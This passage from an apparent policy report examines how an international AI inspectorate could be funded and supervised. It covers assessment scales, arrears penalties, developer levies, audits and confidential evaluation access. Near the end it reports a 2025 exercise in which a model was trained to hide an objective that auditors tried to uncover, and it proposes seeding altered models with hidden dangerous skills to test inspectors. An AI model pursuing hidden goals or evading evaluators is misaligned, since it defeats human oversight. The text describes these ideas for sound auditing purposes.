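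The donors also punished the fund for a problem it had found and published itself. An organization with a less active inspector general might have lost as much money and kept its donors. If the governments paying for an AI inspectorate reacted the same way, its director would have good reason not to look for bad inspections by her own staff.

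## Which funding rules make states pay?

Assessed contributions are mandatory, but a state can still refuse to pay. The members of an AI inspectorate would need to agree on a scale of assessments, which sets each member's share of the budget, and on how to respond when a member does not pay. The scale also affects how large a budget each member will vote for, because a government that pays a large share of any increase has more reason to oppose it.

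### How the scale affects the budget

Suppose the ten member states in the earlier example must each pay a fixed share, *s*, of whatever budget they agree on. A state's benefit is still 2a√G million dollars, so its net gain is 2a√G − sG. An extra dollar in the budget is worth a/√G to the state and costs it *s*. The state therefore wants the budget at which these are equal, G = (a/s)².

If all ten pay equal shares, *s* is 0.1. A small state then wants a budget of (2/0.1)², or $400 million, while Alpha wants $10,000 million. Under a consensus rule, one objection blocks an increase, so the budget stops at $400 million. A majority vote would give the same result, because eight of the ten members are small states.

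If each state instead pays in proportion to its benefit, its share is a/34, so its preferred budget, (a/s)², is 34², or $1,156 million. All ten states then want the same budget, which is also the best one for the group. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl described this solution in 1919.

The table adds two other scales, using invented figures for each state's share of the group's income and computing capacity. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

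| Scale | Shares of Alpha, Beta and each small state | Budgets they want | Budget under consensus | Combined net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10%, 10%, 10% | 10,000; 6,400; 400 | 400 | 960 |
| Benefit | 29.4%, 23.5%, 5.9% | 1,156; 1,156; 1,156 | 1,156 | 1,156 |
| Income | 40%, 12%, 6% | 625; 4,444; 1,111 | 625 | 1,075 |
| Computing capacity | 70%, 20%, 1.25% | 204; 1,600; 25,600 | 204 | 767 |

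Even the worst of these scales does better than voluntary payments, which gave the ten states a combined net gain of $580 million. But a scale also has to attract members. With equal shares, a small state would pay $40 million and have a net gain of $40 million. It gets the same net gain without paying when Alpha pays for everything, so it would have no reason to join.

The scale based on computing capacity could produce a smaller inspectorate than charging every state the same, although it sounds fair to charge the most to the state with the most AI. Alpha would pay 70 percent of every increase and would block any budget above $204 million. If inspections hurt Alpha's companies enough to reduce its *a* from 10 to 4, it would block anything above $33 million.

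Members could drop the consensus rule. On the income scale, the eight small states could then use a two-thirds vote to impose the $1,111 million budget they prefer. Alpha would have to pay $444 million, and its net gain would fall from $250 million to $222 million. It would still be better off than with no inspectorate, but it might refuse to pay the extra, and the small states could not force it to pay by voting. This is probably why governments like to agree on budgets by consensus even where the rules let them vote. In June 2026 the UN's budget committee approved money for the peacekeeping force in Lebanon by 139 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. The European Union complained that votes on this force's finances were becoming too common, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis* (2026).

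### What should the scale measure?

Lindahl's solution requires the members to know each other's *a*, and every state has a reason to understate its own. Suppose Alpha claims that its *a* is 5 and the others tell the truth. The budget falls to $841 million, but Alpha's bill falls from $340 million to $145 million and its net gain rises from $340 million to $435 million. If all ten states halve their figures, the budget drops to $289 million and each state gets only three-quarters of the net gain it would have had if all had told the truth.

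International organizations therefore base members' contributions on things they can measure. The International Maritime Organization uses shipping tonnage, and the World Trade Organization uses each member's share of international trade. Curl favors both scales because members that benefit more pay more. But many owners register their ships in Panama or Liberia, so these countries receive some of the largest bills for ships that mostly belong to foreigners. They can afford the bills because the owners pay them registration fees.

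Curl suggests that a joint AI research organization charge each member country by the number of its researchers who work there. Under this rule, Italy would pay more than Germany at CERN despite having the smaller economy, because Italians make up 16.1 percent of personnel and Germans 9.3 percent. He would cap contributions and require hiring on merit, since members might otherwise manipulate the count.

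#### Intelsat

The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as one model for a joint project to build AI as capable as the best humans at almost all economically useful thinking. Intelsat tied each member's votes to its use of the system, which it first estimated from international telephone traffic. It also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Guam. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes.

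The United States had little reason to understate its use of Intelsat, because a large investment share brought it votes and a financial return. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent regardless of use. Under the operating agreement, which the Cypriot legal database CyLaw reproduces, members supplied capital in proportion to their investment shares, and Intelsat repaid the capital and compensated them for using it. Members also got satellite service and, from the beginning, free access to the system's inventions and technical data.

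An inspectorate could not copy most of this arrangement because it would have no profits to share. Tying votes to payments could also give the leading AI state control over the inspectors of its own companies.

Intelsat's early rule for approving a budget would be easier to borrow. A budget needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent of the total, which required some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent, which Canada, Japan and Australia could supply together, so the Europeans could delay a budget but not block it for good. According to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously anyway. The IPCC has no such deadline, and its members' disagreement over a timetable nearly closed it in 2026. An AI inspectorate could adopt the falling threshold without the permanent veto that Intelsat gave the United States.

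#### Could computing capacity work?

Advanced chips are easier to count than benefits, and an inspectorate would probably keep a register of them anyway. The register would show roughly where inspectors have the most work to do, but not who gains from that work, since an AI accident could do as much harm in a country with no data centres.

It is also unclear which country's computing capacity to count. An American company might own chips in Malaysia and rent them to customers in Japan, and members would have to decide which of the three countries pays. They would also have to agree on how many old chips equal one new one, and would probably have to revise that figure every year or two.

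More seriously, every undeclared chip would reduce a country's bill. Suppose a country has half of all registered computing and leaves a tenth of its chips off the register. Its share falls to 47.4 percent, which saves it $4.8 million a year if the budget is $184 million. A rich country would be unlikely to cheat for that sum, but its officials would have one more reason not to look for missing chips.

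The UN's income-based scale is therefore a safer choice, even though a country's income is only loosely related to how much it benefits from AI inspections. Governments already accept the scale, and no country would shrink its economy to lower its dues. The United States owes 22 percent of the UN's core budget and China 20 percent, according to The Express Tribune (2026). If members want the leading AI states to pay more, they can charge them separately for the direct cost of inspections, as the OPCW does with states that possess chemical weapons.

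### Taking away a vote

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can still let the member vote if it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. Four members had reached that limit in June 2025, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 June 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025).

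In 2026 the United States came close to losing its UN vote over unpaid dues. At the end of April, members owed the UN's regular budget $2.8 billion, of which the United States owed $2.04 billion, China $429 million and Japan $152 million, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). In September the United States paid $725 million, and another $102 million for peacekeeping. A UN spokesman said the country was no longer in danger of losing its vote in 2027, as reported in Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*.

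A week before world leaders met in New York, the United States paid enough of its UN debt to keep its vote, but not enough to clear the debt. The payment is good evidence that the threat of losing a vote can influence even the largest member. A year earlier, Chen (2025), in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, had thought it highly unlikely that the United States would pay the roughly $1 billion it might need to keep its vote, and expected it to lose the vote in 2027 or 2028. The vote may not have been the only reason for the payment, because an American official said that payments would depend on UN reforms.

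After the payment, the United States still owed the regular budget $1.312 billion. All members together owed $1.46 billion, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026), which also reported that 141 countries had paid in full by the end of September. Unpaid peacekeeping contributions totaled $4.1 billion, and two countries owed about 88 percent of that.

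Article 19 does more to make a state pay its current dues than its old debts. A state just below the two-year limit has to pay about a year's dues every year to keep its vote, but it can owe almost two years' dues indefinitely. Under the same rule, a member with a 25 percent share of an inspectorate's $100 million annual budget could hold back nearly $50 million. A one-year limit would halve that sum.

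Interest would take effect sooner. Intelsat charged it on any amount a member had not paid by the due date, according to Omnilex's *Accord d'exploitation relatif à l'Organisation internationale de télécommunications par satellites Intelsat*. At 6 percent a year, a member that paid $25 million eleven months late would owe about $1.4 million more. Many governments can borrow at a lower rate, so they would save money by paying on time. But interest would not persuade a government that has decided not to pay at all.

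Losing a vote also matters less to a state that has power elsewhere in the organization. Chen notes that Article 19 would leave the United States its veto in the Security Council. He adds that the UN bills members separately for most peacekeeping missions, so they can easily pay for some and ignore others. An AI inspectorate should have one governing board, and it should send one bill so that a member can't pay for inspections of its rivals without paying for its own.

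#### States that leave

The threat of losing its vote will not make a government pay if it no longer wants to vote. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 35 organizations outside the UN system and 31 UN bodies, listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). For the UN bodies, this meant ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

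The United States left the WHO later that month, owing what WHO officials said was $278 million. The State Department had announced that it would not pay before leaving, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. The WHO does not accept that the United States has left, because the United States joined in 1948 on terms that allowed it to leave only after meeting its financial obligations. In May 2026 a committee of WHO members agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the debt remains unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* (2026). This seems unlikely to make the American government pay, since it says it has already left the organization.

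Iran, by contrast, was $3.29 million in arrears and paid enough before the meeting to keep its vote. Grenada also paid enough to keep its vote. Nine other countries had already lost theirs, including Afghanistan, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen, where war or poverty is a more likely reason for the missed payments than defiance. The penalty works best on governments that want to remain members and have the money to pay.

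Former members may also expect generous terms if they come back. Seven Soviet-bloc countries walked out of the WHO in 1949 and 1950, and it later let them return after they paid a fraction of their dues. A government thinking of leaving now could reasonably conclude that it would never have to pay in full.

An international body has little chance of collecting money from a state that has left, so it would have to hold the money beforehand. Members of an AI inspectorate could each deposit one year's dues when they join and lose the deposit if they leave with debts. A member with a 25 percent share of a $100 million budget would deposit $25 million. The deposit would cover that government's share for a year while the others looked for a replacement, though it would not stop a determined government from leaving. Some governments might refuse to join if they had to pay the deposit on top of their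 first year's dues.

#### States that cannot pay

During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between paying CERN and keeping its own research institutes open. CERN agreed to suspend Greece's fees and let it remain a member, Curl writes. Expelling Greece would not have raised any money and would have ended research that the other members also valued.

CERN could give Greece lenient terms because Greece was one of its smaller contributors. It would be dangerous to let a large contributor get the same terms by pleading poverty. At the UN, the Group of 77 complained that one member owed a disproportionate share "despite having the capacity to pay", according to the United Nations (2026). Other cases are less clear, because Russia argues that sanctions sometimes prevent a willing country from transferring its money. An AI inspectorate could offer a payment plan to any member whose income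 had fallen by a set percentage, so that the board would not have to judge a government's motives each time.

### Withholding services

A body can also stop providing services to members that do not pay. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies and telecommunications, pauses technical assistance to them. A pause can take effect within weeks, while a member loses its vote at the UN only after two years of arrears. But pausing assistance works only on countries that need it, which are mostly poor and owe little.

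An AI inspectorate would have more to withhold if members made payment a condition of the trade certificates that Trager and colleagues propose. A country that exports $200 million of AI services a year would have little reason to risk its certificate over a $5 million bill. The threat is weaker against a leading AI state, which might expect customers who rely on its products to keep buying them even without a certificate.

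The inspectorate should never withhold the inspections themselves from countries in arrears, because a government could then protect its companies from inspectors by not paying.

### Reserves, endowments and multi-year pledges

Other rules limit the damage when a government pays late, rather than pressing it to pay on time. The simplest is to keep a reserve, but a reserve can run out quickly, as the UN's did. By October 2025 the UN had borrowed all the money in its Working Capital Fund and expected to start on a second reserve that month. After that, it would have only surplus cash from closed war-crimes tribunals, according to the United Nations (2025). It began 2026 with no reserves, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026).

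At both the UN and the IAEA, a reserve would need to hold about five months' spending to cover a year of unpaid contributions from the United States and China. A reserve that large could become an excuse for paying late, so members could require late payers to refill it, with interest, before they regain full voting rights.

The UN made its shortage worse by refunding money it had never received. If one member fails to pay its 25 percent of a $100 million budget, a body can spend only $75 million, so its accounts show $25 million unspent. Under the UN's old rule, the body would have to deduct that $25 million from its members' next bills, and a quarter of the credit would go to the member that hadn't paid. The following year it could collect only $75 million towards a $100 million budget, even if every member paid its new bill in full.

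In June 2026, UN members agreed by consensus to a four-year trial of a rule that returns unspent money only if the UN has actually received it. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the rule would reduce refunds over the next twelve months from $1.5 billion to about $320 million. That would save the UN about $1.2 billion, compared with the $827 million that the United States paid in September. But the rule doesn't make any state pay. *We've Prevented a Crash, Says UN Controller About the Organization's Cash Woes* (Banjo, 2026) quotes Chen's view that the UN must find a way to function when states pay selectively, without rewarding them for it. An AI inspectorate could adopt the new refund rule from its first day at no cost.

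Some organizations ask donors for several years' money at once, in a *replenishment*. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria both hold one every three years. Governments compare their pledges in public, and the organization can plan further ahead. But a bad meeting affects three annual budgets instead of one. In November 2025 the Global Fund asked for $18 billion and received pledges of about $11.3 billion. Governments can also break their pledges. For an inspectorate, a replenishment would suit equipment and research better than salaries, which should come from assessed contributions.

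An *endowment* is capital that an organization invests to fund itself from the returns. The United Nations University receives no assessed contributions and draws part of its income from an endowment that Japan started in the 1970s. It is one of the 31 UN bodies the United States is leaving, but the American government cannot withdraw the endowment when it leaves.

To fund the $184 million inspectorate from an endowment earning 4 percent after inflation, members would need to put in $4.6 billion, or 25 times its annual budget. Governments that hesitate to pay one year's dues are unlikely to agree to that. They could more easily endow a small emergency team, which would need $250 million if it cost $10 million a year. The team could still visit a data centre when members had stopped paying for everything else. But members would have less control over the team because they could not cut its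 funding, so they would need some other way to correct it.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A government that holds back for fear of being the only one to pay can instead promise to pay only if others do. Suppose each of the ten states pledges its benefit share of the best budget of $1,156 million, but owes nothing unless all ten sign. If the agreement fails, Alpha goes back to paying for a $100 million inspectorate alone.

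| State | Pledge ($ million) | Net gain if all sign | Net gain if the agreement fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 340 | 340 | 100 |
| Beta | 272 | 272 | 160 |
| Each small state | 68 | 68 | 40 |

If pledges take effect only when every state signs, each state does better by signing. None can free ride, because its refusal would cancel all the other pledges. But a single hostile government could also cancel them. A similar rule has kept the nuclear test-ban treaty from entering into force for thirty years.

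If the agreement takes effect once states have pledged 90 percent of the money, a single small state can stay out without stopping it, raising its net gain from $68 million to $132 million. If two small states stay out, pledges reach only 88 percent and the agreement fails. A better compromise might be to require only the few largest payers to sign. Their money matters most, and negotiators can deal with three or four governments more easily than with ten. The small states might then free ride, but they could not stop the inspectorate from starting.

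A large state can also make its contribution conditional. If Alpha promises one dollar for every two that others give, each extra dollar in the budget costs Beta 67 cents. Beta then wants a budget of $144 million, of which it pays $96 million and Alpha pays $48 million. Alpha's net gain is $192 million, compared with $100 million when it pays alone. Beta's net gain is $96 million, less than the $160 million it gets when Alpha pays for everything, so Beta will contribute only if it believes Alpha would otherwise give nothing.

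A law can make a state's threat to withhold money unless others contribute more believable. Since 2003, American law has limited the country's contributions to the Global Fund to a third of the total, so other donors must together give two dollars for every American dollar. In 2004 the American government had to hold back part of its contribution because others had not given enough. The limit gave other donors a reason to give more, though they may well have done so without it.

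Matching also makes cuts larger. If other donors withdraw $2 million, Alpha must withdraw $1 million too. In the early 1980s, the United States slowed its payments to the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. The fund's rules allowed the other donors to slow theirs in proportion, and some did. Conditional pledges are therefore more useful for starting an inspectorate than for keeping it going. Once it exists, members should owe their contributions whether or not other members have paid.

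### Fees and levies on developers

Governments could charge AI companies for part of the cost. Curl estimates that audit fees would raise $10 million a year, assuming 45 developers each pay about $200,000, though the exact product is $9 million. That $9 million would cover 18 percent of his lowest budget estimate for enforcing standards, $50 million, but only 2 percent of his highest, $500 million.

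The fee could be much higher. Curl notes that companies listed on American stock exchanges spend an average of $2.2 million a year complying with one financial reporting law. If each of the 45 paid that much, the fees would raise $99 million, more than half of the inspectorate's $184 million budget. The ITU already earns about a fifth of its budget from publications, filing fees and similar charges.

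*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes instead that developers pay a levy of 0.05 percent of their investment in general-purpose AI into a common fund. When the paper was written, this meant $10–50 million a year for each of the largest companies. Ten such companies would supply $100–500 million. The low end would cover more than half of the inspectorate's costs, and the high end would far exceed them. The income would also grow with the industry, which would solve the problem of testing costs rising while the budget stays frozen.

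Koivula and Tlaie designed the fund for private assessors. Companies would join it voluntarily, so a developer that disliked an assessment could stop paying. If the fund were to support an inspectorate, governments would have to make the levy compulsory.

#### The danger of depending on the companies

Inspectors who need a company's money may hesitate to criticize it. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud before Enron collapsed in the early 2000s. They also cite research showing that such incentives bias auditors towards findings that managers like.

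Industry-funded inspection has worked before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers, which grew into the TÜV safety inspectorates. But factory owners had good reason to want strict inspectors because a boiler is most dangerous to the factory that owns it, whereas an AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm its model causes.

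The main safeguard is that the fund, not the company, would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would move to a different company after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties. These rules deal well with the Arthur Andersen problem, in which one client could reward or punish its own auditor.

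They do less to reduce the inspectorate's dependence on the industry as a whole. If a levy rises and falls with investment, an inspectorate that makes developers delay their largest projects also cuts its own income. The members could avoid this by setting the budget first, dividing it according to their usual scale of contributions, and letting each government decide whether to recover its share from developers. The inspectorate would then receive the same amount whatever the companies spent, without having to bill them.

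Leaving collection to governments would also avoid the risk of one country controlling most of the inspectorate's income. If the inspectorate were funded directly by the levy and six of the ten developers were in one country, that country's parliament could remove about 60 percent of its income by repealing one tax. Under an ordinary scale of assessments, the same country might owe 25 percent.

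## Which arrangements make states supervise well?

Member states supervise a body better when checking it is a small burden for each of them, or when a state that checks gains something by it. Some arrangements share the burden among all members. Others rely on people or governments that already have a reason to look closely, such as an unhappy employee or a rival state.

### Auditors on the common budget

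Paying for audits from the common budget stops members from leaving the cost to each other. International organizations fund several kinds of oversight this way. At the United Nations, the heads of three national audit offices share the job of external auditor. An inspector general or internal oversight office looks for waste and misconduct, and a committee of independent experts may tell members whether the auditors are doing their work properly.

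The UN's Joint Inspection Unit has 11 inspectors who review the management of 28 UN organizations. It reports to governing bodies instead of managers, but it cannot give binding instructions, as Capello, Hermie and Chowdhury (2026) point out. Organizations accepted 78.8 percent of the recommendations it made between 2017 and 2024 and say they have carried out 81.2 percent of those, or 64 percent of everything it recommended, according to the Joint Inspection Unit (2026). That overall share is 73 percent for recommendations made in 2017 but 30 percent for those made in 2024, because results take years.

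These figures are uncertain because each organization reports its own progress. The unit listed the ITU as having carried out 40.3 percent of the recommendations it accepted from 2017 to 2024. After updating its entries, the ITU reported 87 percent for 2004 to 2025. The periods differ, but such a large gap suggests that the rate depends partly on how diligently officials fill in a database. In 2026 the unit planned its first check of whether organizations had done what they reported, using a sample of older recommendations.

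The IAEA accepts only 43.7 percent of the recommendations, the lowest rate of the 28 organizations, and calls 38.1 percent "not relevant". It may be avoiding criticism, or reviews written for all UN organizations may not suit an inspectorate. Until recently, organizations did not have to explain such answers. An AI inspectorate could also say that the reviews did not suit its work, unless some of its auditors understood model testing.

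External audits also leave a backlog of open recommendations. The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) carried out 20 of its 31 open audit recommendations, but the auditors then made 23 new ones, so the total rose to 34. At the UN, an advisory committee (ACABQ) questions both auditors and managers, which makes the auditors' warnings harder to ignore. The committee reported receiving the last written answers about the 2024 accounts on 25 September 2025. That is soon enough to correct an accounting rule, but an AI developer might have replaced a badly tested model by then.

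Governments have created many oversight offices despite the temptation to free ride. Grigorescu (2010) examined more than 70 organizations in *The Spread of Bureaucratic Oversight Mechanisms across Intergovernmental Organizations* and found that the relationship between states and officials, together with democratic norms, helps to explain which organizations have these offices. Copying between organizations also helps to explain when the offices were adopted. Formal connections between organizations help the offices spread, according to E-International Relations' *Diffusion Across International Organizations*.

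An oversight office copied from a domestic model can end up doing little. *Horizontal Accountability in Intergovernmental Organizations* (2008) argues that many oversight offices depend too much on the managers they check, and that governments and officials deliberately weakened a domestic model that was already flawed. The founders of an AI inspectorate should therefore have the board, not the director, appoint the head of the oversight office and set its budget. The head should also report to the board without needing the director's approval.

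### Joint reviews by donors

Governments that fund the same organization can share one review instead of each doing its own. Twenty-one countries do this through the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), which published five reviews in 2025. If each country had reviewed those five organizations alone, they would have needed 105 reviews.

Each member of MOPAN pays €283,000 a year, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Luxembourg pays as much as the United States, although it gives international organizations about one-eightieth as much aid. MOPAN spent or committed €6.3 million in 2025, less than 0.01 percent of the $84 billion that its members channelled through these organizations in 2024.

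Anyone can read the reports free, so a government could save the fee by staying out. But only members can attend the closed briefings, many of which take place shortly before board meetings, and choose which organizations to review. Small states may find membership an especially good bargain, since few could review a large UN agency alone.

MOPAN has done little to reduce the number of separate donor assessments. Miranda Hita (2025), in *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations system organizations*, found that these assessments have become more numerous and detailed since 2017. Some donors' laws require separate assessments, and some donors think their own methods are better. Development banks and climate funds, which are not MOPAN members, have also become important donors.

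Donors have little reason to limit their reviews because they usually pay for their own consultants but not always for the staff time their questions take up. More than half of the largest organizations called this burden high. Members can therefore check a body too much as individual donors while supervising it too little as a board. Miranda Hita also found that many board members do not know what conditions managers have accepted from donors. The Joint Inspection Unit (2017) had warned that donors' priorities for reform can compete with those that members have agreed collectively. An AI inspectorate could charge a government the full cost of any extra review and give the results to the whole board.

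Joint reviews can also be too infrequent. MOPAN reviewed UNESCO in 2017–18 and again in 2025, when it found that promised reforms to internal controls were still unfinished. It did not plan to test shorter follow-up reviews until 2026, starting with the African Development Bank and the World Bank. MOPAN's list of past and planned reviews includes no arms-control inspectorate, so its work offers little direct evidence about how to judge inspections.

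### Small boards and lead supervisors

A government has more reason to read an audit report if it sits on a small board, because its vote is more likely to matter. If the other members voted independently and were equally likely to vote for or against dismissing a director, one member's vote would decide the matter 27 percent of the time on a board of 9, but only 10 percent of the time on a board of 61. States often vote in blocs, so these exact percentages are unrealistic. Absences are also easier to notice on a small board.

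Members could also appoint a lead supervisor for each part of the body's work. Japan might supervise model testing for three years while Brazil supervised visits to data centres. Each government would need one specialist instead of several, and members would know which government was responsible if a report went unread.

Relying on volunteers may leave the most needed work undone, because no member may offer to lead it. MOPAN approved 13 reviews for 2025–26 and began seven in 2025, starting early where a member had already agreed to lead. An AI inspectorate could choose lead supervisors by lot and pay for their specialists from the common budget, which would let poorer countries take a turn.

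A small board loses legitimacy because most members must pay for decisions they had no part in. The IAEA's board has 35 of its roughly 180 members, but all members can send the budget back at the General Conference. An AI inspectorate's board might have only nine seats, with the leading AI states holding several of them. Countries without a seat could reasonably suspect those states of protecting their own companies. A safer arrangement would have a small board do the detailed checking and the full membership decide the budget and inspection rules.

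### Patrols and alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways a legislature can supervise an agency. In a "police patrol", legislators regularly examine a sample of the agency's work. With a "fire alarm", they give citizens and interest groups a way to complain, and they step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress had good reason to prefer alarms, because other people do the work of finding problems and legislators can take credit for solving them.

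Governments that neglect routine checks would find it attractive to rely on complaints instead, but complaints about an AI inspectorate would come mainly from one side. Developers will appeal when inspectors are too strict, but not when they are too lenient. If inspectors made ten mistakes of each kind, the board might receive ten complaints about strictness and none about leniency. It could then weaken inspections even though half of the errors came from leniency.

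Outside researchers could supply some of the missing complaints. They can test a model after its release, and if they find a dangerous capability that the inspectors missed, the board should ask why. But some countries have many more researchers and campaign groups than others. In *Allies of Convenience*, McWard (2023) argues that non-governmental organizations and the United States cooperate to control intergovernmental organizations. A board that relied on such groups might therefore hear most about the problems that already worried its most powerful member.

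Employees know about mistakes that outsiders cannot see, but they need protection to report them. In 2018 the Joint Inspection Unit asked UN organizations to improve their whistleblower policies by 2020. The Universal Postal Union still listed this recommendation as open in November 2025 (*Joint Inspection Unit*, 2025).

Some donors invite UN staff to report misconduct directly to them. Miranda Hita objects that this undermines the organization's independence and notes that few agreements require donors to pass on what they learn. The objection is even stronger for an AI inspectorate, where a report to one government could contain a rival country's trade secrets. The inspectorate's employees should instead be able to report misconduct to the oversight office, and then to the board's auditors if the office does nothing.

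Developers also need a right of appeal, because inspectors can be wrong and a mistaken finding could delay a valuable product. The inspectorate could discourage appeals meant only to cause delay by adopting a rule that the losing side pays. Some donor agreements have a similar rule, under which the donor reimburses the cost of a special audit only if its suspicions prove unfounded. Restrictions on a dangerous model should stay in force during an appeal.

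States supervise best when they combine routine checks, such as audits, with warnings from outsiders, such as the press. In the scandal at the UN Office for Project Services, auditors had the evidence, and press coverage gave governments a reason to act on it.

### Data that every member can check

The test-ban commission makes supervision easier by giving its members the raw data from its monitoring stations as well as its own analysis. The treaty leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. A government that doubts the commission's work can repeat the analysis without asking the commission or the other members. The commission's analysts know that any of more than 180 states might find their mistakes.

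An episode in 1997, when the network was still a prototype, shows how scientists can use shared data to correct a powerful state. American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists used recordings from several countries to place the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. Later that year, an expert panel assembled by the CIA concluded that the event was not a nuclear explosion.

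Sharing data does not help a government that has nobody to analyse them. The commission gives national data centres software and training, but many small states still depend on others' conclusions. Even so, they are better off than if only the inspectorate saw the evidence, because they can compare the views of several governments that do not trust each other.

An AI inspectorate could share data about large computing clusters, such as daily electricity use and gaps in remote monitoring, in the same way. It could not safely share every model evaluation, because records of a test for biological weapons might contain instructions for making them, and other test results could reveal how a developer had improved its model.

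### Rivals on the same board

Rival governments have their own reason to supervise, since each wants to know whether the other is getting special treatment. Kleine (2018), in *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners*, compares this to a coalition government, in which a party may place a junior minister in a ministry that its partner controls. She describes a similar arrangement in the European Commission, the EU's executive, where a senior official with a suspected bias towards one country often has a deputy with the opposite bias.

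Kleine argues that states worry less about each other's influence when they can see how far it goes. Otherwise, each will assume the worst and try to gain more influence itself, which can lead to an "influence race" that wastes money and slowly damages cooperation. Placing loyal officials is expensive, so she expects smaller states to rely on existing oversight procedures to learn what the larger ones are doing. Her evidence comes from one unusually powerful bureaucracy, and she presents it as a test of whether the theory is plausible, so it is a limited guide to an inspectorate.

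Distrust between rival states improves supervision more when they can question a body's work than when they can stop it. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. When the team blamed the Syrian government for the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia complained that investigators had not visited the town, which was a legitimate concern about their methods. But Russia also used its veto to stop the Council from renewing the team's mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, who have no vetoes, voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify attackers itself.

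In an AI inspectorate, American officials would look for lenient treatment of Chinese developers, and Chinese officials would do the same for American ones. They could report leniency that the developers themselves would never complain about. A senior American evaluator might have a Chinese deputy who could record a disagreement and send it to the board, but could not block the report.

Rivals may also agree not to scrutinize each other closely. Kleine notes that states sometimes tolerate each other's special influence over the areas they value most. The United States and China could accept lenient inspections of each other's companies, especially if both feared losing trade secrets. Countries with no leading AI developer would bear part of the risk, so some of them should hold seats on the board and be able to order an audit without either power's consent.

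### Who may see a confidential evaluation?

To protect trade secrets without leaving members in the dark, an AI inspectorate could give each group only the information it needs for its task:

| Information | Who sees it | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each inspection, methods and overall result | All members | Whether inspectors did the promised work |
| Summaries of serious findings and disagreements | Governing board | Whether the director responded properly |
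| Full reports and test records | Three auditors with security clearance | Whether the evidence supports the result |
| The model itself | Evaluators at the developer's premises, and auditors watching a repeat test | Whether another team gets the same result |

The three auditors could come from the United States, China and a country without a leading developer. Each would see the same files, and any one of them could tell the board that the evidence did not support a finding. They would keep the technical details secret. A developer might still object to the auditor from a rival country, so all three might have to work in a secure room and leave their devices outside.

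Members could recover some of the advantages of shared data by submitting their own tests. Evaluators would run them on the model and return only the scores. If Canada's score for a model's hacking skills differed greatly from the inspectorate's, the auditors would know which result to check. The number of tests would need a limit, because a government could use hundreds of scores to work out a rival's strengths.

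### Testing the inspectors

A clean record does not prove that inspections work, so auditors can test inspectors with problems whose answers the auditors already know. The OPCW regularly does this with the laboratories that analyse its samples, and a laboratory that performs badly can lose its right to do the work. In 2015 American news media reported that undercover investigators testing airport screeners had got fake weapons or explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts.

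In 2025 researchers at the AI developer Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. One exercise cannot establish how often evaluators succeed, but it suggests that an evaluation may fail because of poor access as well as poor work.

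To test an AI inspectorate, a cooperative developer could prepare altered versions of a real model, some with a hidden dangerous skill. The auditors would mix these with ordinary evaluations without telling the evaluators or the director which models were altered. A team that finds only 60 percent of such skills has an 8 percent chance of passing five tests, but only a 0.6 percent chance of passing ten. Auditors would therefore need at least ten tests to have much confidence in a perfect score.

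Evaluators might recognize the altered models and work harder on them. Auditors can also have a second team repeat a randomly chosen evaluation without seeing the first team's report. Suppose the first team finds 12 dangerous behaviours and the second finds 10, including 8, or two-thirds, of the first team's. If the second team also found two-thirds of all the dangerous behaviours, the total is about 15, and the two teams have found 14 of them. If the teams had only 4 in common, the estimated total would be 30, and they would have found 18.

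This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every behaviour is equally easy to find. Teams that use the same methods tend to miss the same things, which makes the estimate too low. The second team should therefore come from another institute and choose its own tests.

Repeating 2 of the 20 evaluations in the earlier estimate would cost about $9.3 million a year before overheads, or 5 percent of the inspectorate's budget. Repeating a visit to a data centre would cost much less. A second team could arrive unannounced a week later and count the chips again, which would quickly expose inspectors who had spent one day on a five-day job.

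### Staff on loan from governments

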